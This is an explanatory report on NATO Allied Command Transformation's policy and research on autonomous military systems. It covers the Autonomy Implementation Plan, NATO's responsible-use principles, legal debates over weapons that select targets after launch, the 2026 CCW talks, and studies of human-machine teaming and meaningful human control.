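# NATO Allied Command Transformation's work on autonomous systems and human-machine teaming

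## The command and NATO's rules for autonomous systems

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is one of the two strategic commands at the top of NATO's military structure. It prepares the alliance's forces for future war by writing concepts for new ways of fighting, running experiments, setting training standards and leading large parts of NATO's defence planning. The other, Allied Command Operations (ACO), plans and carries out all NATO military operations. ACT's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, had about 750 staff in 2024, and the command also runs centres in Norway, Poland and Portugal, according to NATO's *Allied Command Transformation* (2024). Admiral Pierre Vandier of the French Navy led the command in 2024 and was still in post in November 2026 (NATO, 2026). The headquarters appears in older documents as HQ SACT, after the commander's title, Supreme Allied Commander Transformation.

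NATO's two top commands have divided their work by function since 2003. Before then, they divided it by region, with one responsible for Europe and the other for the Atlantic. The change followed the allies' 2002 summit in Prague, according to Allied Command Transformation's *The Role of NATO and its Strategic Commands*.

ACT can propose, test and coordinate, but it cannot order a country's navy to buy a boat. It sponsors around 20 experiments a year and manages some equipment programmes that the allies fund in common. In NATO's defence planning, it turns political guidance into commitments by each member country to provide particular capabilities. Most of the ships, aircraft and vehicles that NATO would use belong to its member countries, which make them available on terms that NATO says vary from country to country. Task Force X, the series of sea trials that ACT began in January 2025,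 illustrates the limits of ACT's role. The participating nations now lead the buying and deployment in its Baltic project, according to ACT's *Task Force X Expands NATO’s Route from Technology to Operations* (2026).

### Basic terms

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard, whether a sailor steers it by radio from the shore or its own software picks the course. An automated function follows fixed rules, like an autopilot that holds a compass heading. An autonomous function completes its task without human intervention while adapting to its surroundings, like software that detects a fishing net and steers around it. *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*, by Kuptel and Williams, reports on a multinational project on autonomy that ACT led in 2013 and 2014.

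With a human "in the loop", the machine prepares an action and waits until somebody approves it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while somebody watches and can step in. If the radio link drops or the operator looks away, a machine with a human in the loop does nothing further, whereas one with a human on the loop carries on.

Both phrases apply to single functions, so one machine can combine them. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Germany is a Centre of Excellence, which sponsoring nations run and NATO accredits, and its papers are not NATO policy. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) concerns uncrewed aircraft that perform tactical tasks without continuous operator control but still respond to instructions from a human crew during the mission. For attacks on targets, the centre treats "in the loop" and "on the loop" as alternatives and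 prescribes neither. Human-machine teaming is the wider practice of dividing a task between people and machines so that each does what it does better and can respond to the other. There is no agreement on how much a person must know and be able to do for the arrangement to count as meaningful human control.

### The Autonomy Implementation Plan

In September 2022 David van Weel, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, told reporters in Washington that negotiations with the allies on an autonomy document were about to start, as DefenseScoop reported in *NATO about to develop new strategy*. He wanted to keep as much of the document unclassified as possible because he thought secrecy would earn little public trust. Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* quotes him promising "common standards that we expect all the allies to adhere to".

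Defence ministers approved the Autonomy Implementation Plan only weeks later, at their meeting in Brussels on 12 and 13 October 2022. The approval attracted little notice. NATO (2022) mentioned it at the end of a sentence about data analysis, in an announcement mostly about AI, and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's brief on the meeting, *NATO Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2022), does not mention it.

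NATO has made a short summary of the plan public. It contains seven desired outcomes, which amount to the following:

1. The allies share an understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems.
2. They can deploy interoperable "systems of systems" together and manage different levels of autonomy.
3. The allies and NATO have adopted frameworks, policies, standards and doctrine for the longer term.
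4. Allied forces and the NATO Command Structure regularly hold exercises and experiments with the newest autonomous equipment, so as to field it at scale.
5. The allies and NATO have security measures against new threats that involve autonomous systems.
6. The allies and NATO bodies have clear pathways for bringing AI-enabled autonomous systems into service in accordance with international law and NATO's principles for AI.
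7. The public trusts the alliance to use autonomous systems responsibly.

These describe the intended result but not who will do what to reach it. The goal of a shared characterisation implies that the allies still lacked one in 2022, eight years after ACT's project. Van Weel had spoken of common standards that the allies would have to meet, but the summary only makes adopting standards a goal and contains none.

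According to the summary, the allies intend to build "appropriate levels of trust" of three kinds: trust in technology, operational trust and public trust. The summary does not define them. Plausibly, engineers and buyers need grounds to believe that a system performs as specified, commanders and crews need to know when to rely on it during a mission, and citizens need to believe that the armed forces use it properly. "Appropriate" matters especially for crews, because an operator who trusts a machine too much will stop checking it.

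The allies commit to guarding their own systems against interference and deception, protecting their forces, populations and territory from harmful use of autonomous systems, and keeping their technology from adversaries and competitors. They also expect adversaries to spread disinformation that turns the public against military autonomy, and they intend to counter it. This last commitment is slightly at odds with the goal of public trust. Some distrust of military autonomy comes from people with sincere legal and ethical objections, and the summary gives no way to distinguish their criticism from a hostile campaign.

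NATO undertook to align with 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems developed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. A group of government experts adopted the principles in 2019, and the treaty's member states endorsed them that year, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025). NATO's summary highlights that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to all weapons systems, including any lethal autonomous ones, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue. Another principle, which is not in the summary, is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding law, and they do not specify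 what form human control should take.

### The six principles and a patrol boat

The plan's main rules are the six Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in October 2021 as part of NATO's first AI strategy. The plan applies them to AI-enabled autonomous systems. NATO presents the principles as a baseline that adds to existing national and international obligations rather than replacing them. They cover every stage of an AI application's life, from development to use.

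Suppose, for example, that a navy sends an unarmed, uncrewed boat with radar and cameras to patrol the sea above some telecommunications cables. The boat's software detects ships, classifies them as cargo ships, trawlers, warships and so on, and alerts a watch officer ashore when one of them loiters over a cable.

Lawfulness means compliance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply. On a peacetime patrol, the relevant law mostly covers avoiding collisions, respecting other states' waters and handling any pictures of people that the boat stores. If the navy later used the boat's classifications to choose targets, humanitarian law would also apply, and mistaking a trawler for a warship could kill the trawler's crew.

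Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, "clear human responsibility shall apply". The navy would have to decide in advance which officer is responsible for the patrol, and who is responsible if a false alert sends a boarding party onto an innocent ship. That person could not avoid responsibility by saying that the software flagged the ship.

The principle of explainability and traceability requires that people can understand the system adequately and review how it reached its output. It also includes checks at national or NATO level. For the boat, the principle suggests logging the image and radar track behind each classification, the software version, and the confidence score. An investigator could then reconstruct why the software classified a trawler as a warship.

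Reliability, probably the most practical of the six principles, requires that a system have an explicit, well-defined use and be tested within that use. If the developers tested the classifier only on clear summer days in the Baltic, it is unproven on winter nights or among sea ice, and the navy would need new tests before sending the boat into those conditions. A software update would also require new tests, because testing has to continue throughout the system's life.

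Governability covers suitable interaction between people and the machine, the ability to detect unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The watch officer therefore needs a way to stop the boat, and the boat needs a safe routine for when the link to shore fails. Cutting the engine may be the wrong routine, since a boat drifting in a shipping lane is a hazard to other vessels.

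Bias mitigation applies less directly to autonomous systems. The 2021 strategy explains bias chiefly as bias against people based on traits such as gender or ethnicity, though the principle covers any unintended bias in the data or the application. A classifier trained on pictures of large commercial ships might keep flagging small wooden fishing boats as suspicious, and their crews would then face extra inspections. The developers should look for such a pattern and try to correct it.

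All of this is sensible, and a good engineering team would do much of it unprompted, but the wording leaves a lot to whoever applies it. NATO calls for "appropriate" levels of judgment and care, for applications that are "appropriately" understandable, and for "appropriate" human-machine interaction. Two navies could disagree about whether the boat may leave its route to follow a suspect ship while the officer watches or must wait for permission, and about how many wrong classifications in a hundred are too many, yet both could maintain that they had followed the principles. The six principles also cover only AI, so a boat that adapts to its surroundings using simpler control software would fall outside them, although the law would still bind its owner.

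### The Data and AI Review Board

At the October 2022 meeting, the defence ministers also agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board to translate the principles into more exact terms. According to the plan's summary, the board has a role in applying the principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. NATO says the board produces toolkits, shares good practice and develops a certification standard, while the people who run AI projects within NATO periodically assess their own adherence to the principles.

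Once the board issues the standard, compliance will be mandatory for NATO's own bodies and voluntary for member countries. Since the countries own most of the equipment, compliance would very likely be voluntary for the patrol boat. The standard will also be a process standard, which normally covers how an organisation develops and checks its product. Such a standard could establish that the boat's makers kept proper test records without specifying how accurate the classifier must be. The board must also avoid putting up "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

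The board first met on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that the standard was due by the end of that year. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a May 2024 set of slides from NATO headquarters, still listed the board's role as turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits, and mentioned no finished standard. One of the main challenges they listed was that technology was moving faster than the rules for it. The milestones in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, include the start of work on the standard but not its completion. NATO may be using an internal version, but no finished standard or toolkit from the board has surfaced in public.

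NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, during the Washington summit. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the public got only a summary with few details that day. The revision keeps the six principles. According to the summary, the allies now also want assessment templates, review processes and the beginnings of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, which would draw on test centres affiliated with NATO's innovation agency, DIANA. They list accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that merit attention, and so seem to acknowledge that "clear human responsibility" is harder to secure when a person and a machine share a task.

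NATO's digital strategy of January 2026 is more eager in tone. It calls for wider and faster use of AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles (NATO 2026), whereas the 2021 text committed the allies to AI "in accordance with" them. This difference in wording is weak evidence of a looser commitment, because the digital strategy deals with information services in general and elsewhere refers to adhering to the principles.

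### ACT's place in the plan

The public summary of the autonomy plan does not mention ACT. It mentions the NATO Command Structure, which consists of ACT and ACO, only in connection with exercises and experiments. ACT's work includes experiments, so it is an obvious candidate to carry them out. No known public document assigns it a task under the plan, though the full plan might.

ACT has documented links to NATO policy on autonomy through defence planning and the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. Under the revised AI strategy, "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces are expected to come through commitments in the defence planning process, which ACT largely leads. Allied leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan in The Hague in June 2025 to get new technology into service faster. Task Force X-Arctic, which ACT leads, falls under that plan, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO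 launches Task Force X-Arctic to test uncrewed systems*.

The public text of the autonomy plan has no deadlines, prescribes no tests and sets no required level of human control. Under the rapid adoption plan, new products should reach the allies' armed forces within 24 months. NATO adds that market research should generally take 3 months, and testing and integration 12 months once the allies have identified a possible solution. The allies do the contracting and buying themselves. Test sites are also opening, including a NATO range for uncrewed systems in Latvia that began its first testing campaign in March 2026. A navy that wanted the patrol boat would therefore have a timetable for getting it to sea and somewhere to test it, but no published NATO standard for certifying its software.

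## Concept papers and legal analysis, 2014 to today

ACT's project of 2013 and 2014 had already taken up many of the questions that the Autonomy Implementation Plan leaves open. It was part of the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, a programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States contributed to the project. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the EU were observers, although the Dutch did a substantial amount of the work. Of the contributors, Austria, Finland and Switzerland were not NATO members at the time.

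The project consisted of five studies. ACT led those on definitions and military operations, and shared one on ethics and human factors with the United States. Switzerland led the legal study and the Czech Republic the one on technology. The policy guidance that came out of the project in October 2014 is credited to Kuptel and Williams, who both worked on the project for ACT. It is a set of recommendations with ACT's headquarters on the cover, but the contributors state inside that the text does not necessarily reflect the official views of any nation or organisation. It omits all references, so readers need the separate proceedings to check a claim.

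### Functions and systems

Kuptel and Williams separate autonomous functions, which adapt to their surroundings, from automated ones, which follow fixed rules. Some software has features of both. Ship-recognition software typically runs with fixed rules and a fixed set of possible outputs after training, which suggests an automated function, but it can also cope with vessels and weather that nobody anticipated.

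Their more useful argument is that only functions can be autonomous. A machine may have millions of functions, and the phrase "autonomous system" doesn't indicate which of them run without a person. They compare it to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", which may have been informative when radios were new. They would prefer to drop the phrase, but it is too common, so they ask policy makers to use it with "extreme caution" and to add caveats to their speeches and documents. The guidance itself still uses "autonomous systems" throughout, including in its recommendations.

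NATO's 2022 plan uses the phrase "autonomous systems" freely, and its first goal is to agree on a shared characterisation of them. That comes close to defining whole machines as autonomous, which Kuptel and Williams warned against. It could also cause practical trouble, because an ally who hears that a boat is "autonomous" does not know whether it steers itself or chooses its own targets.

Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015) collects 13 chapters by officers, lawyers, engineers and others. ACT published the book with a disclaimer that the opinions were the contributors' own. Williams's chapter on definitions compares dictionaries, engineering standards and military documents. He finds four definitions of "robot" that he cannot tell apart from definitions of an autonomous system. He also points out that a Predator drone is uncrewed only as an aircraft, because the system as a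 whole needs a large ground crew. He recommends the phrase "system with autonomous functions". One definition he quotes, from Britain's defence ministry, is important for the legal argument below. Under that definition, the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

### Choosing a level of human control

Kuptel and Williams describe the division of control between human and machine as the most important trade-off in using autonomous functions, and they list five factors for deciding it. They do not work through an example. Here are the five factors for two functions of the patrol boat, which this time carries a weapon:

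| Factor | Navigation | Target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Which course to steer around traffic | Which vessel to attack |
| Command relationship | The officer sets the route and the boat adjusts it | The officer approves each target, or sets limits beforehand |
| Operating environment | Charted waters with known collision rules | Enemy vessels among trawlers and ferries, some of them in disguise |
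| Risk of a wrong decision | Collision or grounding, though the officer can often correct a bad turn | Civilian deaths and possible escalation, which nobody can undo |
| Military benefit | The boat keeps patrolling when its radio link fails | Faster attacks, including when the enemy jams the link |

Most people would probably conclude that the boat can steer itself while someone watches but should wait for approval before it fires. Because the factors have no weights, the list helps people argue in an orderly way but does not settle the argument. A captain who expects a swarm of fast attack boats, for example, could cite the last row to argue for letting the boat fire without approval.

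The remaining three trade-offs concern how the software behaves. Algorithms tuned for well-understood situations may do badly in unexpected ones. Software that executes its plan efficiently may be slow to replan when circumstances change. Boats that decide for themselves can respond faster but are harder for headquarters to control centrally. Kuptel and Williams also found too little evidence to claim that autonomy generally saves money. Several recent deployments of uncrewed systems had needed unforeseen extra staff to process data and look after the machines.

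In the book's chapter on levels of autonomy, Theunissen and Suarez explain with examples from aviation why more autonomy is not always better. They use a ten-level scale from 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the action if a human approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. They apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision-warning system can therefore gather and analyse data at level 10 but only suggest a manoeuvre to the pilot.

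The clearest example is automatic landing. The safety target is one catastrophic accident in a billion landings, or 10⁻⁹. In one type of landing, the pilot must decide by a height of 100 feet whether to continue, based on whether the runway is visible. Designers assume that this check reduces the risk by a factor of ten. The automatic system can therefore have a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, because 10⁻⁸ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁹. Without the pilot's decision, the system has to reach 10⁻⁹ alone, and the manufacturer has to prove that it does.

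Keeping a human involved also has drawbacks. Theunissen and Suarez cite seven categories of automation failure, six of which arise only when people still have a part in the function. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 commanded a descent of 3,200 feet a minute, believing they had set a descent angle of 3.2 degrees, and the aircraft hit a hillside. American F-16 fighters, by contrast, have a system that overrides the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent. Its first officially reported rescue was in November 2014. The two engineers would give the machine authority when only seconds remain, and otherwise have it calculate the options and let a person choose.

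This method is hard to apply to weapons. Aircraft designers work towards an agreed accident rate, but there is no agreed rate for mistaken attacks. Theunissen and Suarez accept that anyone who intended to hand over such decisions would first have to set thresholds and performance requirements.

### Where people decide before an attack

Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine then writing a doctorate in law, contributed the book's main argument about weapons. He thinks the debate has focused too much on what the machine can do. People can ensure that an attack complies with the law of war by choosing carefully when and where to use a weapon. The law does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians.

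He supports the argument with NATO's 2008 targeting doctrine. Suppose that enemy tanks are advancing towards a river. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, first sets the goals of the campaign and approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces. The military process then has six phases:

1. **Goals.** The commander's staff work out what effects they need, such as stopping the tanks short of the river, and distinguish military objectives from civilian ones.
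2. **Targets.** They study the enemy, choose targets, check the intelligence and the law, obtain approval and set priorities.
3. **Capabilities.** They compare the available weapons and reject any that would probably cause excessive civilian harm.
4. **Assignment.** The commander matches weapons to targets and passes on any restrictions to the unit that will attack.
5. **Planning and execution.** The unit repeats these steps in more detail, looking at matters such as civilian movements and the time of day. Its commander approves the attack, and somebody releases the weapon.
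6. **Assessment.** The staff judge the results and decide whether to attack again.

The crucial moment is in phase 5, when a person can influence the violence for the last time. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. Roorda also considers a platform that searches an area for tanks and fires when it finds one. In that case, the moment comes when the platform is launched, before anyone knows which tank it will hit.

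Whoever makes that decision needs to know the current situation, how the weapon will behave, what could change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and their orders require. Roorda says they should postpone or cancel the attack if they are not convinced that its effects will be lawful. They can also shrink the search area, shorten the mission, or restrict the weapon to targets that do not resemble anything civilian nearby. He notes that commanders may, paradoxically, restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because they find the sophisticated weapon's behaviour harder to foresee.

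This works well enough for an hour-long search over empty desert that aircraft have just scouted, because few civilian objects look like a tank and the officer has good grounds to expect a lawful result. It works much less well for a day-long search for military trucks along busy roads. Roorda would presumably tell the officer not to launch, which is consistent, but human control would then consist entirely of a forecast. On the British definition that Williams quotes, the officer may be unable to forecast the machine's individual actions.

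Roorda's description of NATO doctrine complicates his argument. He writes that when forces find a target that planners have not yet studied in detail, they must collect more data and get an authority's approval before attacking it. A tank that the platform finds an hour after launch seems to be such a target, since the planners knew the type of vehicle but not that particular one. Either the machine skips the approval, or the officer's decision to launch counts as approval for every tank in the area. The second reading may be lawful, but it is a looser check than the doctrine seems to intend.

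Attackers also have a duty to cancel an attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. After Roorda's point of no return, no human can cancel the attack. If a bus full of refugees stops beside the tank, the attack goes ahead unless the machine recognises the problem. The machine's ability to distinguish civilians from military targets therefore does matter, and more so the longer it searches.

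Roorda makes a good case that people can sometimes lawfully use a weapon that picks its targets after launch, but he does not establish that a human launch decision is always enough for meaningful control. He defines the decision loop so broadly that it would include a weapon that searches for targets by itself for a week. An analysis of doctrine can identify who is supposed to decide and what they ought to know, but testing whether a tired staff officer can predict the machine's behaviour requires experiments, which Roorda does not provide.

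### Existing law and the case for a treaty

The project's legal experts concluded that international law does not prohibit states from delegating military functions to machines, provided that the machines can be used in full compliance with that law. Each state has to review its new weapons and judge for itself whether they meet this condition. Kuptel and Williams add that policing is harder for machines than combat. In war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, but in policing, human rights law allows deadly force only in response to what a person is doing. A machine would therefore have to judge the immediate danger and whether lesser force could still work.

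The experts also saw no need for a special treaty to establish state responsibility. A state is responsible for the harm its machines do, and it generally cannot plead ignorance of their faults if it was negligent or reckless. They expected injured states and individuals to have more trouble finding a court that would give them a remedy, a problem that also exists with ordinary weapons. Commanders and operators would remain criminally responsible for breaches they commit, order or culpably fail to prevent. The ethical part of the guidance, however, warns that responsibility for a malfunction will be harder to determine than with traditional equipment, and recommends dividing it clearly between designer, commander and operator.

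If an officer launches the tank-hunting platform on good intelligence and it destroys an ambulance, the state is responsible, but possibly no individual has committed a war crime, because that requires a guilty state of mind. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn of an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. They think complex systems make the gap worse because their parts can interact in ways that nobody programmed. Roorda had already argued in 2015 that such gaps are not unique to these weapons and should be dealt with through criminal law.

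The 2014 conclusion holds up on the narrow point of state responsibility, but it does not address the main argument for a treaty, which concerns what states may build and use. The law could assign responsibility perfectly after every attack and still permit machines that choose human targets. Some people consider such machines an affront to human dignity, however accurate they are, and Kuptel and Williams list this among the objections to take seriously.

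Governments have discussed the matter for years under the CCW. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an instrument, under a mandate from the treaty's members that left open the instrument's legal nature (UN, 2025). One background paper for the group, in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the diplomats' vocabulary differs from both NATO's and Washington's. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN meeting.

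The treaty's review conference followed in November. Seven countries, including the NATO member Belgium, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. When the conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set to oppose binding rules. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

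The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules countries propose could be binding or optional. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. His title blames both powers, but the final objections he describes are Russian. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while conceding that it might be seen less favourably.

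NATO members are therefore on both sides of the dispute, and for now each ally sets its own policy on how much human control its weapons need beyond what existing law requires.

### Whose rules apply to a shared system

Kuptel and Williams warned that countries in a coalition would have different rules about what machines may do, so every partner would need to know which functions were autonomous and which decisions the machine could take. Their guidance recommended an agreed standard for expressing the level of human control, but NATO has not published one since.

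Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, raises the problem that even a common way of describing control would not tell allies how much of it to require. He imagines several allies whose sensors and weapons form one network. One requires a human to authorise every attack, another lets machines attack freely within an approved area, and a third treats the same attack as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. The network acts before anyone can resolve the difference, and a cautious ally may find out afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid. Responsibility might lie with the country that owned the weapon, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network. NATO's principles require accountability but do not specify which of these is responsible.

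Oktenli's evidence that allies disagree does not fully support his argument. He cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejects lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, and an American directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The German government behind that agreement left office in 2025. The two positions also overlap, since a weapon that an officer launches within tight limits might satisfy both. He shows that the policies differ, but does not identify an actual attack that one ally would permit and the other would forbid. He acknowledges that the disagreement is not yet a crisis.

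NATO commanders have long faced a version of this problem with national caveats, which are restrictions that countries place on the use of their own forces. Roorda's six phases give allies several opportunities to agree on limits before a launch. Oktenli objects that autonomous weapons are meant to act faster than this deliberate process allows. That is true of decisions during the attack, but commanders can still load restrictions into the system the day before, although they would need a rule about whose restrictions to load.

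He proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that the shared system apply the strictest one. On the ten-level scale, if one ally allowed machines to attack only with approval (level 5) and another allowed them to attack and then report (level 7), the network would run at level 5. A single number would leave out the size of the area, the length of the mission and the type of target, all of which Roorda considers important. The rule would also hold every ally to the most cautious one's threshold, which could be disastrous against incoming missiles, and countries might keep their best weapons off the network to avoid this. Many would be reluctant to disclose their rules of engagement in such detail.

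His other two suggestions are easier to accept. The system should record which threshold it applied to each attack, and allies should rehearse disagreements about thresholds in their exercises. Rehearsals would at least show which differences on paper lead to different decisions.

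## Research on human-machine teaming and human control

The main recent NATO studies of how people share work and decisions with machines come from outside ACT's staff. The Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) in the Netherlands, JAPCC and the Swedish Defence Research Agency jointly studied teaming in headquarters. The Science and Technology Organization (STO), NATO's research network, studied meaningful human control. NATO members and partner countries choose which STO projects to join and use their own resources.

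Little on the public record links ACT to this work. ACT coordinates the Centres of Excellence and periodically assesses them for accreditation, but it does not necessarily sponsor their studies. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025) presents the headquarters study as a joint effort of the two centres and does not mention ACT. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, draws on the STO's project and does not mention ACT either. NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020) is indirectly connected to ACT because it quotes the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, the programme behind ACT's project of 2013 and 2014, on the importance of human control.

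### Teaming in headquarters

*Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (Saylam, Bakx and colleagues, 2025) examines the officers who plan and direct an operation. The study was presented in Stockholm in November 2025 as a follow-up to NATO's Cross-Domain Command concept, which concerns how commanders coordinate across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. An operation to protect undersea cables, for example, might combine patrol boats, satellite pictures and defences against hackers targeting the boats' radio links. Software could merge the reports and suggest responses, but the staff would have to decide which reports and suggestions to trust.

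The researchers reviewed the literature and military doctrine, examined two systems already in use, and interviewed experts. One system was Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to find objects of military interest in imagery. The other was Delta, which gives Ukrainian forces a shared digital map of the battlefield. The abstract attributes the interviews to C2COE, where most of the researchers worked, but does not give the number of interviews. If the experts were the centre's staff, they may well have shared the researchers' outlook.

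A study like this can collect problems that practitioners recognise, but it cannot establish that a staff makes better decisions with machine teammates than without them, because it does not compare the two. Its prediction of a "paradigm shift" in command is therefore expert judgement.

NATO C2COE's *Workshop* page lists the study's seven proposals:

1. Design teaming into the headquarters as a whole, including its people and procedures, instead of adding software to old structures.
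2. Let roles, authority and the machine's level of autonomy shift during an operation where appropriate.
3. Have people and machines adapt to each other, with software that learns the staff's preferences.
4. Teach "system literacy", meaning enough knowledge of the whole arrangement to interpret, supervise and challenge what the machine produces.
5. Train in realistic conditions, not ideal ones.
6. Use regular outside checks and varied scenarios to stop people and machines from converging on one view.
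7. Keep human skills in practice, because people who rely on automation lose the ability to take over from it.

The third proposal creates much of the need for the sixth. If a commander usually prefers cautious options, software that learns from her choices may stop offering bold ones, and she will then take its agreement as confirmation. Outside checks could catch this, but the list does not specify how often to make them or how much disagreement is desirable.

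Shifting authority between people and software is also hard to reconcile with NATO's principle of clear human responsibility. For example, software that normally suggests where to send patrol boats might start sending them itself on a busy night. Someone must have the right to allow that change, and the staff must know it has happened. Software that keeps learning would also need repeated testing, since earlier results may no longer apply.

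Later in November, the researchers took their proposals to a workshop in Rotterdam. In timed discussions, groups of four or six participants considered what they could do immediately, which practical steps they would propose, and what was missing from the list. Participants wanted formal and informal training in system literacy, including what information an AI system has and how it arrived at it. They also wanted wargames that fully incorporate the new technology. Some favoured starting immediately and learning on the job.

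The participants thought that trust grows only over time and needs deliberate attention. They also suggested that AI must be trustworthy or at least feel trustworthy. Making AI only feel trustworthy is a poor goal, because a well-designed screen can make bad advice feel reliable, and officers who feel more trust may check the advice less.

One workshop participant asked, "What is it exactly that humans can do better?" The question is awkward for human-machine teaming, which divides work according to what each side does better, because any fixed answer is likely to become outdated as AI improves. Participants proposed dividing work by performance instead of by a set list of tasks. This makes sense, but it would require measuring how people, machines and mixed teams perform on the same work, and the workshop produced only opinions. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming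 in Command and Control* (2026), the paper that followed in January, emphasises culture, system literacy, trust and training.

### Competing definitions of control

A staff that can challenge its software has some control over it, but experts disagree about how much control is enough. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". Boardman and McNeish list "appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive" as alternatives to "meaningful", and "judgment", "involvement" and "supervision" as alternatives to "control". The choice of term can matter in practice, because an officer can exercise judgment before a launch and have no influence afterwards, whereas "control" more naturally suggests that she can still intervene.

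Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise definitions of human control at both extremes. They consider it too permissive to count a commander's decisions at the planning stage as sufficient. They call this view the Dutch approach, and it resembles Roorda's argument in ACT's 2015 book. It gives little guidance when forces pursue targets that appear unexpectedly, and it is especially troubling when the weapon operates among civilians. They also reject a single strict protocol for all autonomous weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship needs different rules from a robot that searches buildings.

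Legal scholars tend to define meaningful human control in terms of the attack. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides control into awareness, weaponeering (choosing and configuring a weapon for its target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The STO's research group on the subject, HFM-330, adopted a broader working description, under which people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one.

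This description covers military success as well as law and ethics, and it applies to AI beyond weapons. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and unlike Kwik's framework it does not mention accountability. An officer who set tight limits the day before an attack could satisfy it if she was well informed and the limits worked. The description therefore allows the planning-stage control that Amoroso and Tamburrini distrust, but an officer who launches a weapon with little idea of what it will find would not be "informed".

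### Control in name only

Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also discussed "nominal human control", in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or ability to change what happens. An organisation might put someone in this position to satisfy a policy. That person can also serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

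An STO exploratory team had earlier identified six dimensions of control, which help to locate the problem. Each is a matter of degree. The first scenario in NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of HFM-330, concerns an armed ground robot in a tunnel. Suppose that soldiers send such a robot ahead of them to look for enemy fighters, that civilians may be sheltering inside, and that an operator watches from the entrance. Her control could fail in six ways:

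| Dimension of control | A failure in the tunnel |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The screen offers "fire" and "wait", when the best option is to withdraw |
| Ability to affect the system | Rock blocks the radio signal, so the robot never receives the order to stop |
| Time | The robot announces a target and fires two seconds later |
| Understanding of the situation | The picture does not reveal whether a man is carrying a rifle or a crutch |
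| Understanding of the system | The operator does not know that dust makes the robot's classifications unreliable |
| Ability to predict | She cannot tell what the robot will do if it meets a crowd |

The more machines an officer supervises, the less time she has for each one. If she supervises ten patrol boats and each sends an alert every five minutes, she receives 120 alerts an hour. At two minutes per proper check, she can deal with 30 of them. She must ignore the other 90 or approve them without checking them properly, yet an organisation chart would still show a human in the loop for every alert. Oktenli worries about the same problem with lethal force, when a machine proposes an attack faster than anyone can review it.

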